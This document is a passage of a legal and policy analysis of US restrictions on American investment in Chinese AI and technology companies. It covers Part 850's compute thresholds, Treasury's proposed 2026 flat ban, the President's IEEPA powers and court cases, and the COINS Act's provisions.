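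Thresholds also spare small developers, although Part 850's reporting threshold of 10²³ operations spares fewer than one might expect. DeepSeek priced its chips at $2 an hour. At that price, and with the efficiency DeepSeek reported for V3's main training run, 10²³ operations would cost about $160,000, which many start-ups with venture capital could afford. Reaching 10²⁵, the threshold for a ban, would cost about $16 million, before salaries, failed experiments and data. The ban therefore excludes the many companies that cannot pay for a run of that size, which is roughly what a rule aimed at the most capable models should do.

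The efficiency problem is more serious because it gets worse every year that Treasury leaves the threshold unchanged. Treasury could lower the threshold as training methods improve, but falling costs also let more ordinary companies train models above any fixed level, and a lower threshold would cover more of them. Raising it to exclude those companies would miss efficient developers with dangerous models. No single compute threshold solves both problems for long, so a workable rule would need regular revision and probably a direct test of what a model can do.

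A government laboratory can use classified methods to test directly whether a model helps with cyberattacks, but an investor has no access to those methods. The rule uses compute, a crude measure, partly because a fund's lawyer has to apply it.

### The proposed flat ban

Treasury's October 2026 proposal would instead ban American investment in a covered foreign person that develops any "super intelligence system", regardless of the system's purpose or how little computation went into it. Stan (2026), in *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals*, traces the name to President Trump's executive order of September 29, 2026, which renamed AI. Researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical AI far more capable than people, but the proposal's term doesn't require that capability and could cover a modest chatbot.

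Rhodium Group summarizes the proposed definition as covering "anything that runs on a model", including agent software (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf), humanoid and industrial robots, autonomous vehicles and drones. Part 850's definition was already broad, as the US-China Business Council complained, but the tests for purpose and compute have so far excluded most ordinary products. Without those tests, the definition alone would determine which AI companies Americans may fund.

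Rhodium Group attributes the proposed change to AI advancing too fast for a single benchmark to distinguish advanced models. Treasury has good reason to think so, because efficient training can save a lot of computation. But although a fixed compute threshold becomes outdated, it doesn't follow that every AI system is dangerous enough to justify a ban. Congress didn't require Treasury to make this choice either. The COINS Act allows the Treasury Secretary to set technical parameters for AI, according to Treasury's press release, reprinted as *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026). Treasury could have proposed a lower compute threshold, or required notice of investments in every AI company and banned investments in some.

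Lawyers differ on how large a change this is. The law firm Wiley, in *Treasury's Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026), says the proposal keeps the program's general framework, with "modest changes" to the technologies and countries it covers. WilmerHale calls the AI provision significantly more restrictive than the present rule. WilmerHale's description is more accurate for AI because, although the proposal keeps the structure of bans and notices, an investor could no longer report an AI deal and go ahead with it.

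### Three companies under the new definition

Suppose a start-up in Chengdu has trained its own customer-service chatbot, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens, using about 3.6 × 10²² operations. The model has no military, surveillance or other listed use. An American can now buy shares in the company without notifying Treasury. The proposal would make that investment illegal because the model would count as a super intelligence system. This is the clearest example of the proposal's added reach, and the security benefit is hard to see unless the investor's money and advice would help the company develop something more dangerous.

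The proposal would ban investments in robot makers that now require only a notice. Part 850, the present rule, does not define "control of robotic systems", so an investor may be unsure whether the phrase covers a vacuum cleaner that plans its own route. The proposal would remove such doubts by including robots that run on a model, but it would treat the vacuum cleaner like a humanoid robot. The investment in Noematrix by Amidi's fund would probably have been illegal under the proposal, because at about $92,000 it was above the $50,000 minimum that the Associated Press reports for the new rule. Treasury could then have sought to make the fund give up the shares as well as pay a fine.

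The hardest case is a company that buys access to someone else's model and adapts it. Part 850 defines "develop" to include design and substantive modification, and the proposal carries over some of the existing definitions. If it keeps this one, a company that retrains a bought model on a large collection of medical records has probably developed an AI system, while a shop that types its opening hours into a ready-made chatbot probably has not. Many companies fall between these examples because they write elaborate instructions for a model, connect it to databases and other software, and sell the result as their own product without changing any of the model's parameters.

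Rhodium Group's reading suggests that the proposal covers many of those companies, because agent software would itself count as a super intelligence system. A company would be covered for building a product on top of a model, even if it did not modify the model. The Chinese start-up Manus built its agent on other developers' models, including Anthropic's Claude. The American venture capital firm Benchmark invested in Manus in 2025, and Treasury struggled to justify its review of the deal, according to Rhodium Group. Manus later moved to Singapore, which made it less clear whether the company was still Chinese. The compute test was also a poor fit, because other companies had done most of the training.

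A wide reading of "develop" could cover far more than technology start-ups. A Chinese supermarket chain that subscribes to a chatbot only uses AI, but if its engineers build a model to predict how much milk each branch will sell, the chain has arguably developed a system that runs on a model. Unless the final rule exempts tools that a company makes for its own use, an American buying a stake in a private retailer, bank or factory in China would have to ask what its software department does.

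### What Treasury would gain and lose

A flat ban would address several failings of the compute test. A developer could not escape it by distilling a stronger model, training more efficiently or understating its token count. Investors would have no reason to prefer a laboratory that stays just below 10²⁵ operations. They would also have less to calculate, but compliance may not take less work. Jason Chipman, a partner at WilmerHale, told the Associated Press that the rule would require more substantial compliance programs. Because the ban would cover many more companies, a brief look at a company's business may no longer be enough to show that the ban doesn't apply.

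Replacing the compute thresholds with a flat ban would lose the most precision for the small companies that the thresholds now exempt. The proposed $50,000 minimum would exempt small investments, not small companies, so a two-person chatbot company could take $40,000 from an American but not $400,000. The Associated Press reports that the proposal would still exclude stock purchases, so an American who could not invest $400,000 in that company might still buy exchange-traded shares in a developer with models a hundred times larger. This difference makes sense only on Treasury's theory that the danger comes from the help that accompanies private investment. Even on that theory, helping a frontier laboratory should matter more than helping a maker of customer-service software, and a flat ban would treat the two alike.

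Treasury would also lose information. It reported in its proposal that it received about 100 notices of chip and AI investments in the program's first 21 months. Once AI deals were illegal, law-abiding investors would stop making them and have nothing to report, and anyone who broke the ban would be unlikely to file a notice. Treasury would then know less about which young Chinese AI companies are attracting foreign interest, which is part of what it would need to judge whether the ban was too broad.

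The evidence against a fixed threshold of 10²⁵ is strong, but the evidence for banning investment regardless of training compute is much weaker. A ban on investment in the most capable or most dangerous developers, with notices for the rest, would have produced more security benefit per blocked deal, but Treasury would have had to keep deciding which developers those were. A flat ban spares officials that work but will block many harmless investments.

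The proposed rule would not apply retroactively, according to Wiley. An American who wants to buy shares in a private Chinese AI company this month must therefore still estimate its model's training compute by asking how many parameters the model uses and how many tokens it was trained on.

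## Could the President restrict this investment without a new law?

President Biden created the outbound program without a new law, and he very probably had the power to do so. IEEPA, which Congress passed in 1977, gives the President broad control over dealings in foreign property during a declared emergency. In February 2026 the Supreme Court rejected President Trump's use of IEEPA to impose tariffs, but most of its reasoning does not apply to a ban on buying shares. The program was much more vulnerable to a President deciding to change or end it than to a legal challenge. Its legal basis still matters to investors because Part 850 depends on IEEPA until Part 851 replaces it.

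### What IEEPA requires

The President must identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to the country's security, foreign policy or economy that comes entirely or substantially from abroad. The President must then declare a national emergency over that threat, which gives the President a set of economic powers. Those powers may be used only against the declared threat, and a new threat requires a new declaration. An emergency over Chinese military technology could not justify a limit on AI lending meant to protect American banks.

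The *International Emergency Economic Powers Act* gives the President very wide powers, including to "regulate", "nullify" or "prohibit" a long list of dealings such as acquiring, holding and transferring property. These powers apply only if a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest" in the property and the person or property concerned is subject to US jurisdiction.

The California fund's purchase of a tenth of the start-up in Hangzhou meets both conditions because the fund is American and is acquiring shares in a company in which Chinese nationals have an interest. The foreign interest doesn't have to be Chinese. An American pension plan that invests in a London fund is dealing in property with a British interest, so Part 850 can cover the plan's stake even though the United States doesn't consider Britain a threat. IEEPA would not cover the purchase of a Texas start-up in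 which no foreigner had an interest, however dangerous its AI was.

IEEPA also allows the President to demand reports under oath before, during or after a transaction, so the notice requirement is probably the part of the program with the clearest legal support. One commenter on Treasury's draft rule objected that requiring notices would do nothing about the threat Biden had identified, which may be a fair criticism of the policy.

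Congress kept several checks on these powers. The President must consult Congress "in every possible instance" before using them, report to it immediately afterward, and report again at least every six months. Under the National Emergencies Act (U.S. Code, Title 50), each house must meet every six months to consider a vote on ending the emergency. Until 1985 Congress could end an emergency by concurrent resolution, without facing a veto. It now needs a joint resolution, which the President can veto, so in practice it needs two-thirds of both houses to end an emergency that the President wants to keep.

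To renew the emergency each year, the President must publish a notice and send it to Congress during the 90 days before its anniversary.

### How Biden used it

To restrict American investors under IEEPA, Biden had to find a threat with a foreign source, which the statute requires even when the President restricts Americans. In his August 2023 executive order, he found that the countries of concern posed such a threat by pursuing long-term strategies to advance sensitive technologies, removing barriers between civilian and military industry, and acquiring and diverting foreign technology for military dominance. He also found that American investments risked making this threat worse. These findings were a sensible fit with IEEPA's requirement.

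Biden declared the emergency in the same order and let Treasury use any of his IEEPA powers it needed to carry the order out, including the power to void a prohibited deal or force the investor to sell. Treasury could add or remove technologies within chips, quantum technology and AI, but it could only recommend that the President add another sector. Adding biotechnology would therefore have needed a new presidential decision, though not necessarily a new law.

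The claim of an emergency is the least convincing part of the case for this authority. Biden described "comprehensive, long-term strategies", and Trump referred to "ongoing activities" when he renewed the emergency on August 3, 2026 (Federal Register, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to the Advancement by Countries*, 2026). Neither phrase suggests a sudden crisis. But Presidents have long used IEEPA for lasting problems, and dozens of IEEPA emergencies remain in force, including one from the Iranian hostage crisis over four decades ago.

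A court would probably be reluctant to second-guess the emergency declaration. In the tariff case, the government argued that judges could not review such a declaration, and the Supreme Court decided the case without settling that point. Presidents from both parties have also made the same finding, which helps the government. Trump had already renewed Biden's emergency once, in August 2025, with a message to Congress that appears in *House Document 119-81*.

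### The objections to Treasury's authority

One commenter on the draft rule told the U.S. Treasury Department that IEEPA did not authorize it. The statute protects the import and export of information, including publications, films and news feeds, with exceptions for matters such as espionage and some export controls. The commenter argued that the rule was really an attempt to regulate the sharing of information, in the form of access to expertise and professional networks.

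Treasury replied that the rule regulates transactions. Giving a Chinese company access to expertise or contacts is not a covered transaction, and Part 850 expressly excludes any conduct that IEEPA protects.

Treasury's reply should succeed, but the objection is stronger than the reply suggests. IEEPA bars the President from regulating information even "indirectly", and Treasury's main reason for restricting American capital is the advice and contacts that come with it. A challenger could argue that Treasury was banning share purchases to stop the flow of knowledge.

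The rule is easier to defend in court because it still allows knowledge to flow, for instance through paid advice, although this gap weakens the program as policy. A share in a company is also very unlike the publications and films that Congress listed as examples of information.

The same commenter raised a narrower objection based on the 2018 law that strengthened CFIUS. That law created the post of Assistant Secretary of the Treasury for Investment Security and required the holder's duties to be "principally related" to CFIUS. Congress did not mention an outbound program among those duties. The commenter argued that running one would violate the requirement, and that staff hired under the law's special hiring power also had to work mainly on CFIUS.

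Treasury answered that CFIUS would remain the office's main work, judged by budget, staff and time, and that nothing in the 2018 law limited the President's powers under IEEPA. Both answers are persuasive. The word "principally" leaves room for other duties, and the program has received only about five chip and AI notices a month. Even if outbound work had come to dominate the office, Treasury could have moved it elsewhere. The objection concerned which officials could run the program, so it did not cast doubt on the President's power to create one.

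Another commenter asked Treasury to consider *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, which the Supreme Court decided in June 2024, a week after Treasury issued the draft. Judges had previously deferred to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. After *Loper Bright*, they must decide for themselves what the statute means, so an agency that relies on a broad reading takes a greater risk in court.

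When Treasury defended its statutory authority, it wrote that IEEPA "unambiguously" authorizes the President to regulate transactions in foreign property, but it did not address *Loper Bright*. If Treasury is right, it doesn't need courts to defer to its interpretation. IEEPA also allows regulations "prescribing definitions", which gives Treasury a solid basis for defining terms such as "covered foreign person".

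Treasury's position is strong for an ordinary purchase of shares in a Chinese start-up but weaker in borderline cases. Suppose one American buys shares from another in an American holding company that earns most of its income from a stake in a Chinese laboratory. It is debatable whether any foreign national has an interest in those shares, and a judge would now decide the question without deferring to Treasury.

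### Does the tariff ruling reach investment bans?

In 2025 Trump used IEEPA to impose tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China over illegal drugs, and on nearly all trading partners over trade deficits. Small businesses and twelve states sued. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that IEEPA does not authorize the President to impose tariffs.

The government had relied on the President's power to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. Chief Justice John Roberts answered that a tariff is a tax and the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. When Congress lets a President impose tariffs, it uses words such as "duty" and normally limits their size or duration. The government couldn't name any other statute in which a power to "regulate" included a power to tax. The government's reading would also have made IEEPA partly unconstitutional, because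 the statute covers exports as well as imports and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

None of this reasoning applies to a ban on buying shares, because a ban raises no revenue and the statute explicitly allows the President to "prohibit" the "acquisition" of foreign property. Roberts gave "prohibiting transactions" as an example of what IEEPA permits, and cited a 1995 order that banned dealings with people who threatened the Middle East peace process.

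In an opinion that two other justices joined, Justice Elena Kagan counted nine verbs and eleven kinds of dealing in IEEPA's main grant of power, which combine into 99 possible actions. Ninety-eight of them plainly involve penalties, restrictions or controls on foreign commerce, and none of those raises revenue. Reading the remaining one, "regulate importation", to include tariffs would have made it the only one that does. A ban on acquiring shares in a Chinese AI company is clearly among the 98.

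The dissenters would have given the President even more power. According to The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Tariffs Core to Trump Economic Agenda*, they wrote that neither the challengers nor the majority disputed the President's power to impose quotas or total embargoes. They thought it illogical to allow an embargo but forbid a tariff. A Court that agrees the President can impose embargoes is unlikely to reject a ban on some investments.

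Part of Roberts's opinion could cause more trouble for the program, though only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined it. That part applied the *major questions doctrine*, under which the government must show clear authorization from Congress before it uses a power of extraordinary economic and political significance. Roberts wrote that emergency statutes are not exempt from the doctrine, and that tariffs are not exempt just because they affect foreign affairs. He left open how the doctrine applies to other foreign affairs powers.

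A challenger could have argued that regulating American investment in a whole foreign industry was such a power. Congress had considered outbound restrictions several times and declined to enact them, and courts have sometimes counted that kind of refusal against an agency that acts anyway.

But the program was small compared with the government actions in these cases. The government projected that the tariffs would cut the deficit by $4 trillion, an earlier case involved the cancellation of $430 billion in student debt, and a case about power plants involved billions of dollars in compliance costs. Treasury estimated that complying with Part 850 would cost up to $9.2 million a year. That estimate leaves out the profits investors lose on banned deals, but even with a generous allowance for them, the program would still be far smaller than the tariffs.

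Presidents had also used IEEPA to restrict American investment abroad before this program, but none before Trump had used it to impose a tariff. In April 2022, for example, Biden used IEEPA in Executive Order 14071 to ban all new American investment in Russia. It would be odd if IEEPA allowed that ban but not a narrower one on investment in China.

The ruling would matter if a President wanted to discourage these investments by charging investors a levy. A 20 percent levy on American purchases of Chinese AI shares would restrict investors less than a ban, but it would almost certainly need a new law because it would raise revenue.

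The Supreme Court has not ruled on outbound investment, and Roberts declined to define the full extent of the President's power to regulate imports. The legal case for the program is therefore a prediction of how the Court would rule, though a fairly safe one. The government has kept using emergency powers against foreign transactions since the tariff ruling. In May 2026, for example, Trump renewed an IEEPA emergency over foreign information technology (*Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Securing the Information and*, Federal Register, 2026).

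An investor who won a lower-court case against Part 850 might still have had to follow it during an appeal. Tariff challengers faced a similar delay. Lower courts ruled against the tariffs in 2025 but paused their own decisions, so the tariffs stayed in force until the Supreme Court ruled, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

### Xiaomi and the need for evidence

A President can have the power to ban an investment and still lose in court because officials applied the ban badly. This happened with an earlier restriction on American investment in China.

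In November 2020 Trump declared an IEEPA emergency in Executive Order 13959 and banned Americans from buying publicly traded securities of companies on a Defense Department list of "Communist Chinese military companies". He later required Americans who already owned such securities to sell them within 365 days of the company being added to the list. The order covered exchange-traded shares, which Part 850 does not restrict, but only those of companies on the list. A 1999 defense law set the criteria for the list. For example, a company qualified if it was owned by, controlled by or "affiliated with" the Chinese military or a government ministry.

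On January 14, 2021, the Defense Department listed Xiaomi, then the world's third-largest smartphone maker. Xiaomi sued and won a preliminary injunction three days before the ban on its securities was due to begin. In *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia described how little evidence the department had.

The department had explained the listing in a two-page memo that misquoted the law. It relied on two facts: Xiaomi was investing heavily in 5G and AI, and its chief executive had received an award as an "Outstanding Builder of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics". More than 500 entrepreneurs had received that award since 2004, including the heads of an infant-formula company and a chili-sauce brand. Xiaomi's competitors were also putting 5G and AI into their phones. The court held that military uses for these technologies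 were not enough to make a company a military one, because that reasoning could cover almost any Chinese technology company.

The government also lost on the meaning of "affiliated". It argued that a shared purpose or close association was enough, but the court required effective control or common ownership. The court reached these conclusions even though judges give the government extra deference on national security.

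The ruling did not question the President's power to ban Americans from buying the securities. The law firm Wiley noted in *DC District Court Blocks Xiaomi Designation As Communist China Military Company* that the injunction covered only Xiaomi, but thought it could undermine other listings. Executive Order 13959 remained in effect, and the government could have defended a listing with better evidence.

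Part 850 mostly avoids this problem because officials don't have to label a company before the ban applies. The rule covers a start-up that trains a large enough model, whether or not it has any link to the army. The Xiaomi court's point about AI would therefore be a poor argument against the rule itself.

Evidence becomes important when Treasury punishes someone. To defend a fine in court, Treasury would probably have to show that the Chinese company did a listed activity and that the investor knew or had reason to know it. Two facts from an annual report might not be enough. If Amidi had challenged its fine, a judge would have expected Treasury to name the activity that made the Noematrix deal notifiable.

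More recent cases about a successor to the Defense Department's list show that companies can also demand a fair procedure. In August 2026, the D.C. Circuit held in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026) that the department should have shown a Chinese sensor maker the unclassified evidence, and let it respond, before listing it. National security alone did not justify skipping that step. The court noted that it had applied similar requirements in 2014 to a President's order blocking a corporate acquisition. If Treasury used IEEPA to make a particular investor sell its shares, that investor could plausibly ask for the same protection.

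Courts sometimes rule against the company. Four days before the Hesai ruling, the same court rejected three of the drone maker DJI's four arguments against its listing, including a due process claim (McNabb, 2026, *Appeals Court Partially Reverses Ruling in DJI Challenge to Pentagon Designation*). DJI stayed on the list while the remaining issue went back to a lower court.

### What a later President could have undone

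Before Congress acted in December 2025, the President already had firm power to ban ordinary purchases of shares in Chinese AI companies and to require reports. The Supreme Court had heard arguments in the tariff case that November but did not rule until February 2026, and its ruling removed some of the doubt about IEEPA.

IEEPA could probably have supported a broader program too. Biden's order allowed Treasury to ban investment only in technologies that posed a "particularly acute" threat, a standard that a customer-service chatbot would be unlikely to meet. But a President could have rewritten the order to cover every Chinese AI developer. If the flat ban that Treasury proposed in October 2026 had relied on IEEPA, it would have been more open to legal challenge than Part 850, because it is less closely tied to military danger. IEEPA's text would still have favored the government.

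Trump could have ended the program without giving a reason or asking Congress. He could have revoked Biden's order, ended the emergency by proclamation, or let August 9 pass without a renewal notice. Treasury could still have pursued penalties for earlier violations, but Americans could have started making the banned investments again. Congress would have had to pass a law to restore the restrictions, probably over the President's veto.

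This made IEEPA a poor basis for a long-term policy. A venture capital fund commonly lasts about ten years, which includes at least two presidential elections, and under IEEPA alone the President would have had to renew the restrictions every year. A Chinese founder who wanted American money could have waited for a new President, and an American fund could have prepared to resume investing.

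## What did Congress authorize in December 2025?

The COINS Act lets the Treasury Secretary ban American investments in certain foreign technology companies and requires the Secretary to make investors report many of the investments that stay legal. The reporting system has to exist until the Act expires on December 18, 2032, but a future Secretary could lift every ban before then. Congress therefore fixed only part of the problem with a program that one President could end.

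The Act is Title LXXXV of the defense law for fiscal year 2026. Its main part, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 8521* (2025), adds a new title to the Defense Production Act of 1950, which also contains CFIUS's powers.

### Why earlier versions failed

Members of Congress who wanted outbound restrictions disagreed for years about how to choose the targets. Some wanted rules for whole technology sectors, which would cover a new start-up from its first day. Others wanted sanctions on named companies, which investors could look up on a list.

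In July 2023, the Senate voted 91 to 6 for a reporting requirement that applied by sector. Patrick McHenry, then the Republican chair of the House Financial Services Committee, preferred sanctions on named companies, and negotiators left the Senate's text out of that year's defense law.

In December 2024, negotiators from both parties put an earlier version of the COINS Act into a large bill to keep the government open. President-elect Trump and Elon Musk attacked the bill, mostly over its length and spending, and House leaders replaced it with a much shorter one that had no provisions on outbound investment. Because the dispute was about the whole bill, the bill's failure is weak evidence that members opposed restricting investment.

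A year later the Act passed as part of the defense bill, with what O'Melveny's *New Law Refines Scope of Outbound Investment Security Program* (2025) describes as broad bipartisan consensus. The negotiations were private, but the text looks like a bargain between the two camps. Supporters of sector rules got powers over whole technologies, while those who preferred sanctions on named companies got a separate subtitle, which appears in CustomsMobile's *Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security* (2025). That subtitle lets the President stop Americans from investing in Chinese companies that knowingly have significant operations in defense or surveillance technology. Financial firms got exceptions for listed shares, bank lending and underwriting, and skeptics of the restrictions got an expiry date.

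### Optional bans and compulsory notices

Under the Act, the Secretary "may prohibit" a US person from knowingly making a covered deal in a *prohibited technology*. Within 450 days, by March 13, 2027, the Secretary "shall issue regulations" that require US persons to report covered deals no later than 30 days after completion.

Despite its name, a "prohibited technology" is one in which Treasury may ban deals. Until Treasury does so, those deals are legal under the Act but subject to the notice requirement. If a Treasury Secretary lifted the ban on quantum computing deals in 2029, for example, an American fund could buy into a Chinese quantum start-up but would have to tell Treasury.

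Lifting a ban in this way would take longer than revoking an executive order. Treasury would have to publish a draft, consider comments and give reasons that could survive a lawsuit. It also has quicker ways to let money through. It can exempt a single deal in the national interest, as long as it notifies the congressional committees within five business days and identifies the interest at stake. It can also exempt a whole category of transactions that it finds to be in the national interest, and Congress did not require the five-day notice for that. An administration that wanted to offer Beijing investment access in return for rare-earth exports would probably start with a category exemption.

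In a nonbinding "sense of Congress", Congress found that restricting certain investments was necessary to protect national security and foreign policy, and that the President should use the new powers. It was worried about technologies that help an adversary's military modernization, surveillance state and human rights abuses. But the Act's test for adding technologies does not mention human rights, so Treasury could not add a sector on that ground alone.

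### Countries, technologies and deals

The Act names six countries of concern: China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, and Venezuela "under the regime of Nicolas Maduro Moros". Treasury's October 2026 proposal covers all of them except Venezuela, according to Wiley's briefing, *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions*. Treasury probably left Venezuela out because Maduro lost power in January 2026. China is still the country that matters in practice, since American sanctions already rule out most investment in the others.

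Congress gave Treasury no power to add countries to the list by regulation. If Chinese laboratories began moving to a friendly neighboring country, Treasury would have to reach them through their Chinese owners or managers, or the President would have to act under IEEPA.

The Act lists five technology sectors: semiconductors and microelectronics, AI systems, quantum information technologies, high-performance computing and supercomputing, and hypersonic systems, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. Part 850 does not cover high-performance computing or hypersonics, according to JD Supra's *FY 2026 NDAA Includes New Statutory Framework for Outbound Investment Restrictions*.

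Congress allowed Treasury to ban semiconductor deals only if they involve "advanced" technology, but to require notice of deals in any semiconductor technology. Congress did not put "advanced" before "artificial intelligence systems", which helps Treasury defend its proposed flat ban on AI deals.

Treasury may define the sectors' technical parameters "as reasonably needed for national security purposes" and may add a category of technology that enables "the military, intelligence, surveillance, or cyber-enabled capabilities" of a country of concern. Either change requires public comment and consultation with five congressional committees, which have no veto. Under President Biden's order, Treasury could only recommend a new sector to the President, so the Act shifted considerable discretion from the President to the Secretary.

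The list of covered deals mostly follows Part 850. Treasury may add new types of deal that contribute to the same four capabilities, again after consultation and comment. The exception for publicly traded securities is now part of the statute, which makes it much harder to remove. A Secretary who wanted to restrict ordinary portfolio investment, as some members of Congress do, would probably have to persuade the President to use other powers or ask Congress to amend the Act.

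### The "direction or control" test

Under Part 850, whether a company is a covered foreign person depends mainly on where it is based and whether Chinese persons own half of it. The Act keeps both tests and adds two categories. Members of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee and the political leaders of any country of concern now count as covered foreign persons themselves. Any foreign company subject to the "direction or control" of a country of concern, or of an entity based there, also counts.

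Suppose a Shenzhen company owns 30 percent of an AI start-up in Singapore. The other owners are Singaporean, but a contract lets the Shenzhen company choose the chief executive and approve the budget. Under Part 850, the start-up would not count as Chinese. The Act allows Treasury to treat it as Chinese because the Shenzhen company can direct the business without owning half of it.

This closes an obvious loophole but gives investors more to check. An investor can usually get a list of shareholders, but control by contract may depend on a side letter that the start-up does not want to disclose. Congress left Treasury to define "direction or control" in its regulations, and the amount of extra checking depends on that definition.

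The Act also lacks Part 850's rule covering a holding company of any nationality if more than half of its revenue or spending comes through covered Chinese companies. Treasury could still try to reach such a company because the Act covers "direct or indirect" acquisitions. An American who buys shares in a Dubai company that owns part of a Chinese laboratory has arguably acquired an indirect interest in the laboratory.

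### Limits on Treasury

Rules about foreign affairs are normally exempt from the requirement to take public comments, but Congress required Treasury to take them here. It also applied the ordinary law on judicial review. An investor can therefore challenge the final rule in court by arguing that Treasury exceeded its powers, ignored a serious comment, or gave poor reasons.

Congress also wrote that Treasury "should", as far as practicable, adopt "the least burdensome alternative that achieves regulatory objectives". Because Congress used "shall" elsewhere in the same section, a court would probably treat this limit as advice. Commenters can still cite it. If a biotechnology company proposes a notice requirement in place of a ban, Treasury will have to explain why notices would not be enough.

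The Act puts the burden of proof on Treasury when it acts against someone for breaking a ban. Congress tried to do the same for missed notices but seems to have made a drafting mistake. The burden-of-proof clause in the section on notices refers to "the prohibition set forth in subsection (a)", but that subsection contains a duty to report, not a prohibition. The mistake may not matter much, because the general law on formal agency hearings already puts the burden on the party seeking an order. But Treasury's only penalty so far, against Amidi, was for a missed notice, so the clause would first come up in a case like that.

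Treasury can impose civil fines as large as those under IEEPA and can force an investor to sell a stake acquired in violation of a ban. Congress applied IEEPA's criminal penalties to the Act's sanctions subtitle but not to this part. An investor who deliberately broke a rule based only on the new title would therefore apparently not face IEEPA's 20-year maximum prison term. Lying in a notice would still be a crime under other laws.

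To help investors, Treasury must also set up a process for answering questions about whether a planned deal would fall under a ban, either confidentially or through anonymized public guidance. The answers do not bind Treasury, but investors currently have to decide this themselves. Treasury may publish a database of covered companies. Investors could use it to confirm that a company is covered but not to rule one out, because the database would be incomplete by design.

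### Reports, money and the end date

Congress will learn much more about the program than before. Treasury and Commerce officials must testify by December 18, 2026, and every year for five years after that. Treasury must also send Congress a report by June 18, 2027, and every year after that. The report must list every enforcement action and notice from the preceding year, with the parties' names and what made the deal reportable. It must also identify further technologies that may pose an "acute threat", explain why, and describe any technology that Treasury has removed from the prohibited class.

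The chair and the senior minority member of a responsible committee can jointly ask Treasury about a particular technology. Treasury must then decide whether the technology may pose an acute threat and give its reasons. If it finds a threat, it must recommend a ban or a notice requirement, but it does not have to adopt either.

The public will see less, because the Act exempts notices from freedom-of-information requests and Treasury may put parts of its reports in a classified annex. Treasury can publish anonymized data if it finds that doing so serves national security. Researchers who want to know where American money is going will depend on what Treasury chooses to publish.

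Congress authorized $150 million a year for the first two fiscal years after the Act, starting with the one that began in October 2026. The authorization only permits the spending, and Congress has to appropriate the money separately. If Congress appropriated the full amount, the program would be large for a workload of about five notices a month. A budget of that size makes more sense if Treasury also looks for unreported deals, and the Act requires Treasury to set up a process for finding them.

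The President may appoint up to 15 people without the usual competitive ranking of candidates, and Treasury and Commerce may hire the same way with no stated maximum. This hiring authority resolves the earlier objection that Treasury was using staff Congress had meant for CFIUS.

If Part 851 takes effect around the March 2027 deadline, about five years and nine months of the Act's seven-year life will remain. A ten-year venture capital fund that starts in 2027 will probably outlive the Act. The fund could still be penalized for a banned investment it made while the Act was in force, because a general federal law preserves penalties for violations of a temporary statute after it expires.

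### Powers that stay with the President

Congress added that nothing in the new title may be read to "negate" the President's authority under other laws, and it named IEEPA. Without this clause, a challenger could have argued that a detailed law on outbound investment displaced the President's general emergency powers over the same subject. Courts often apply the more specific of two conflicting statutes.

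The clause also lets the executive branch avoid several of the Act's limits. Under a declared emergency, the President could add a country, ban purchases of listed shares or act without consulting the five committees, if IEEPA allowed it. Treasury could keep Part 850 in force under Biden's order if a court struck down Part 851. If Congress lets the Act expire in 2032, a President could continue the bans under IEEPA, though this would involve yearly renewals and uncertainty.

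The sanctions subtitle gives the President another way to restrict investment in listed shares, despite the exception for them. It covers "significant amounts of equity or debt instruments" of the Chinese defense and surveillance companies described above, and has no exception for exchange-traded securities. The power applies only to companies in those two sectors, so it would not cover a maker of customer-service chatbots.

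### Does the Act support what Treasury has proposed?

Treasury's October 2026 proposal is the first real test of these powers. Even after the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision, when Congress has expressly asked an agency to define a term, judges must respect that choice and check that the agency stayed within its bounds. The COINS Act contains many such requests. For example, its definitions of "covered foreign person" and "prohibited technology" are both expressly subject to Treasury's regulations.

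Of the major changes, the one covering American executives of foreign firms has the clearest support in the Act. Under Part 850, a US citizen who is a partner at a Singaporean fund can lead a notifiable deal without telling Treasury. The proposal would require her to file a notice personally, according to Rhodium Group. Treasury must require notices of covered deals, and the Act's list of those deals includes knowingly directing "prohibited transactions or notifiable transactions by foreign persons", so a rule that left her out would have been harder to justify.

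It is less clear whether the duty is wise. She may owe her fund a duty of confidence, and her colleagues may not want an American partner who has to describe their deals to the US government. She could avoid filing by recusing herself, but at present she has to recuse herself only from prohibited deals. Rhodium Group expects the change to complicate recusal. Some funds may find it simpler to keep Americans off their investment committees.

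The proposal would cover more companies by including those whose management a Chinese person can direct through votes, by contract "or otherwise". The statute plainly supports covering the Singapore start-up that takes orders from a Shenzhen company.

The support is weaker for companies that private Chinese citizens control. Rhodium Group reports that the proposal counts control by a Chinese citizen or permanent resident, as well as by a company or government body. But the Act refers to control by a country of concern, its government, its political leaders, or an entity incorporated, organized or based there. An engineer in Singapore with a Chinese passport is not obviously any of these. Treasury's best answer is that Part 850 already counts ownership by Chinese citizens and that Congress told Treasury to build on Part 850. That answer will probably succeed, but it relies more on Congress's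 general approach than on the definition's wording.

Treasury would also treat the place where a company does most of its business as a "principal place of business", even if the headquarters is elsewhere. Rhodium Group links this change to Manus, the agent start-up that moved to Singapore, and expects it to cover many Chinese biotechnology firms registered in the Cayman Islands. The phrase has a narrower meaning in some other laws. In a 2010 case about which courts could hear a lawsuit, the Supreme Court read the phrase to mean the place from which officers direct the company, normally the headquarters. Treasury can point out that Congress wrote "*a* principal place of business", which suggests a company may have more than one.

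Biotechnology is not on the Act's list of sectors, but Treasury can add a sector, so the omission does not rule out the proposal. The new category must enable military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, and some of what Treasury wants to ban fits that test much better than the rest.

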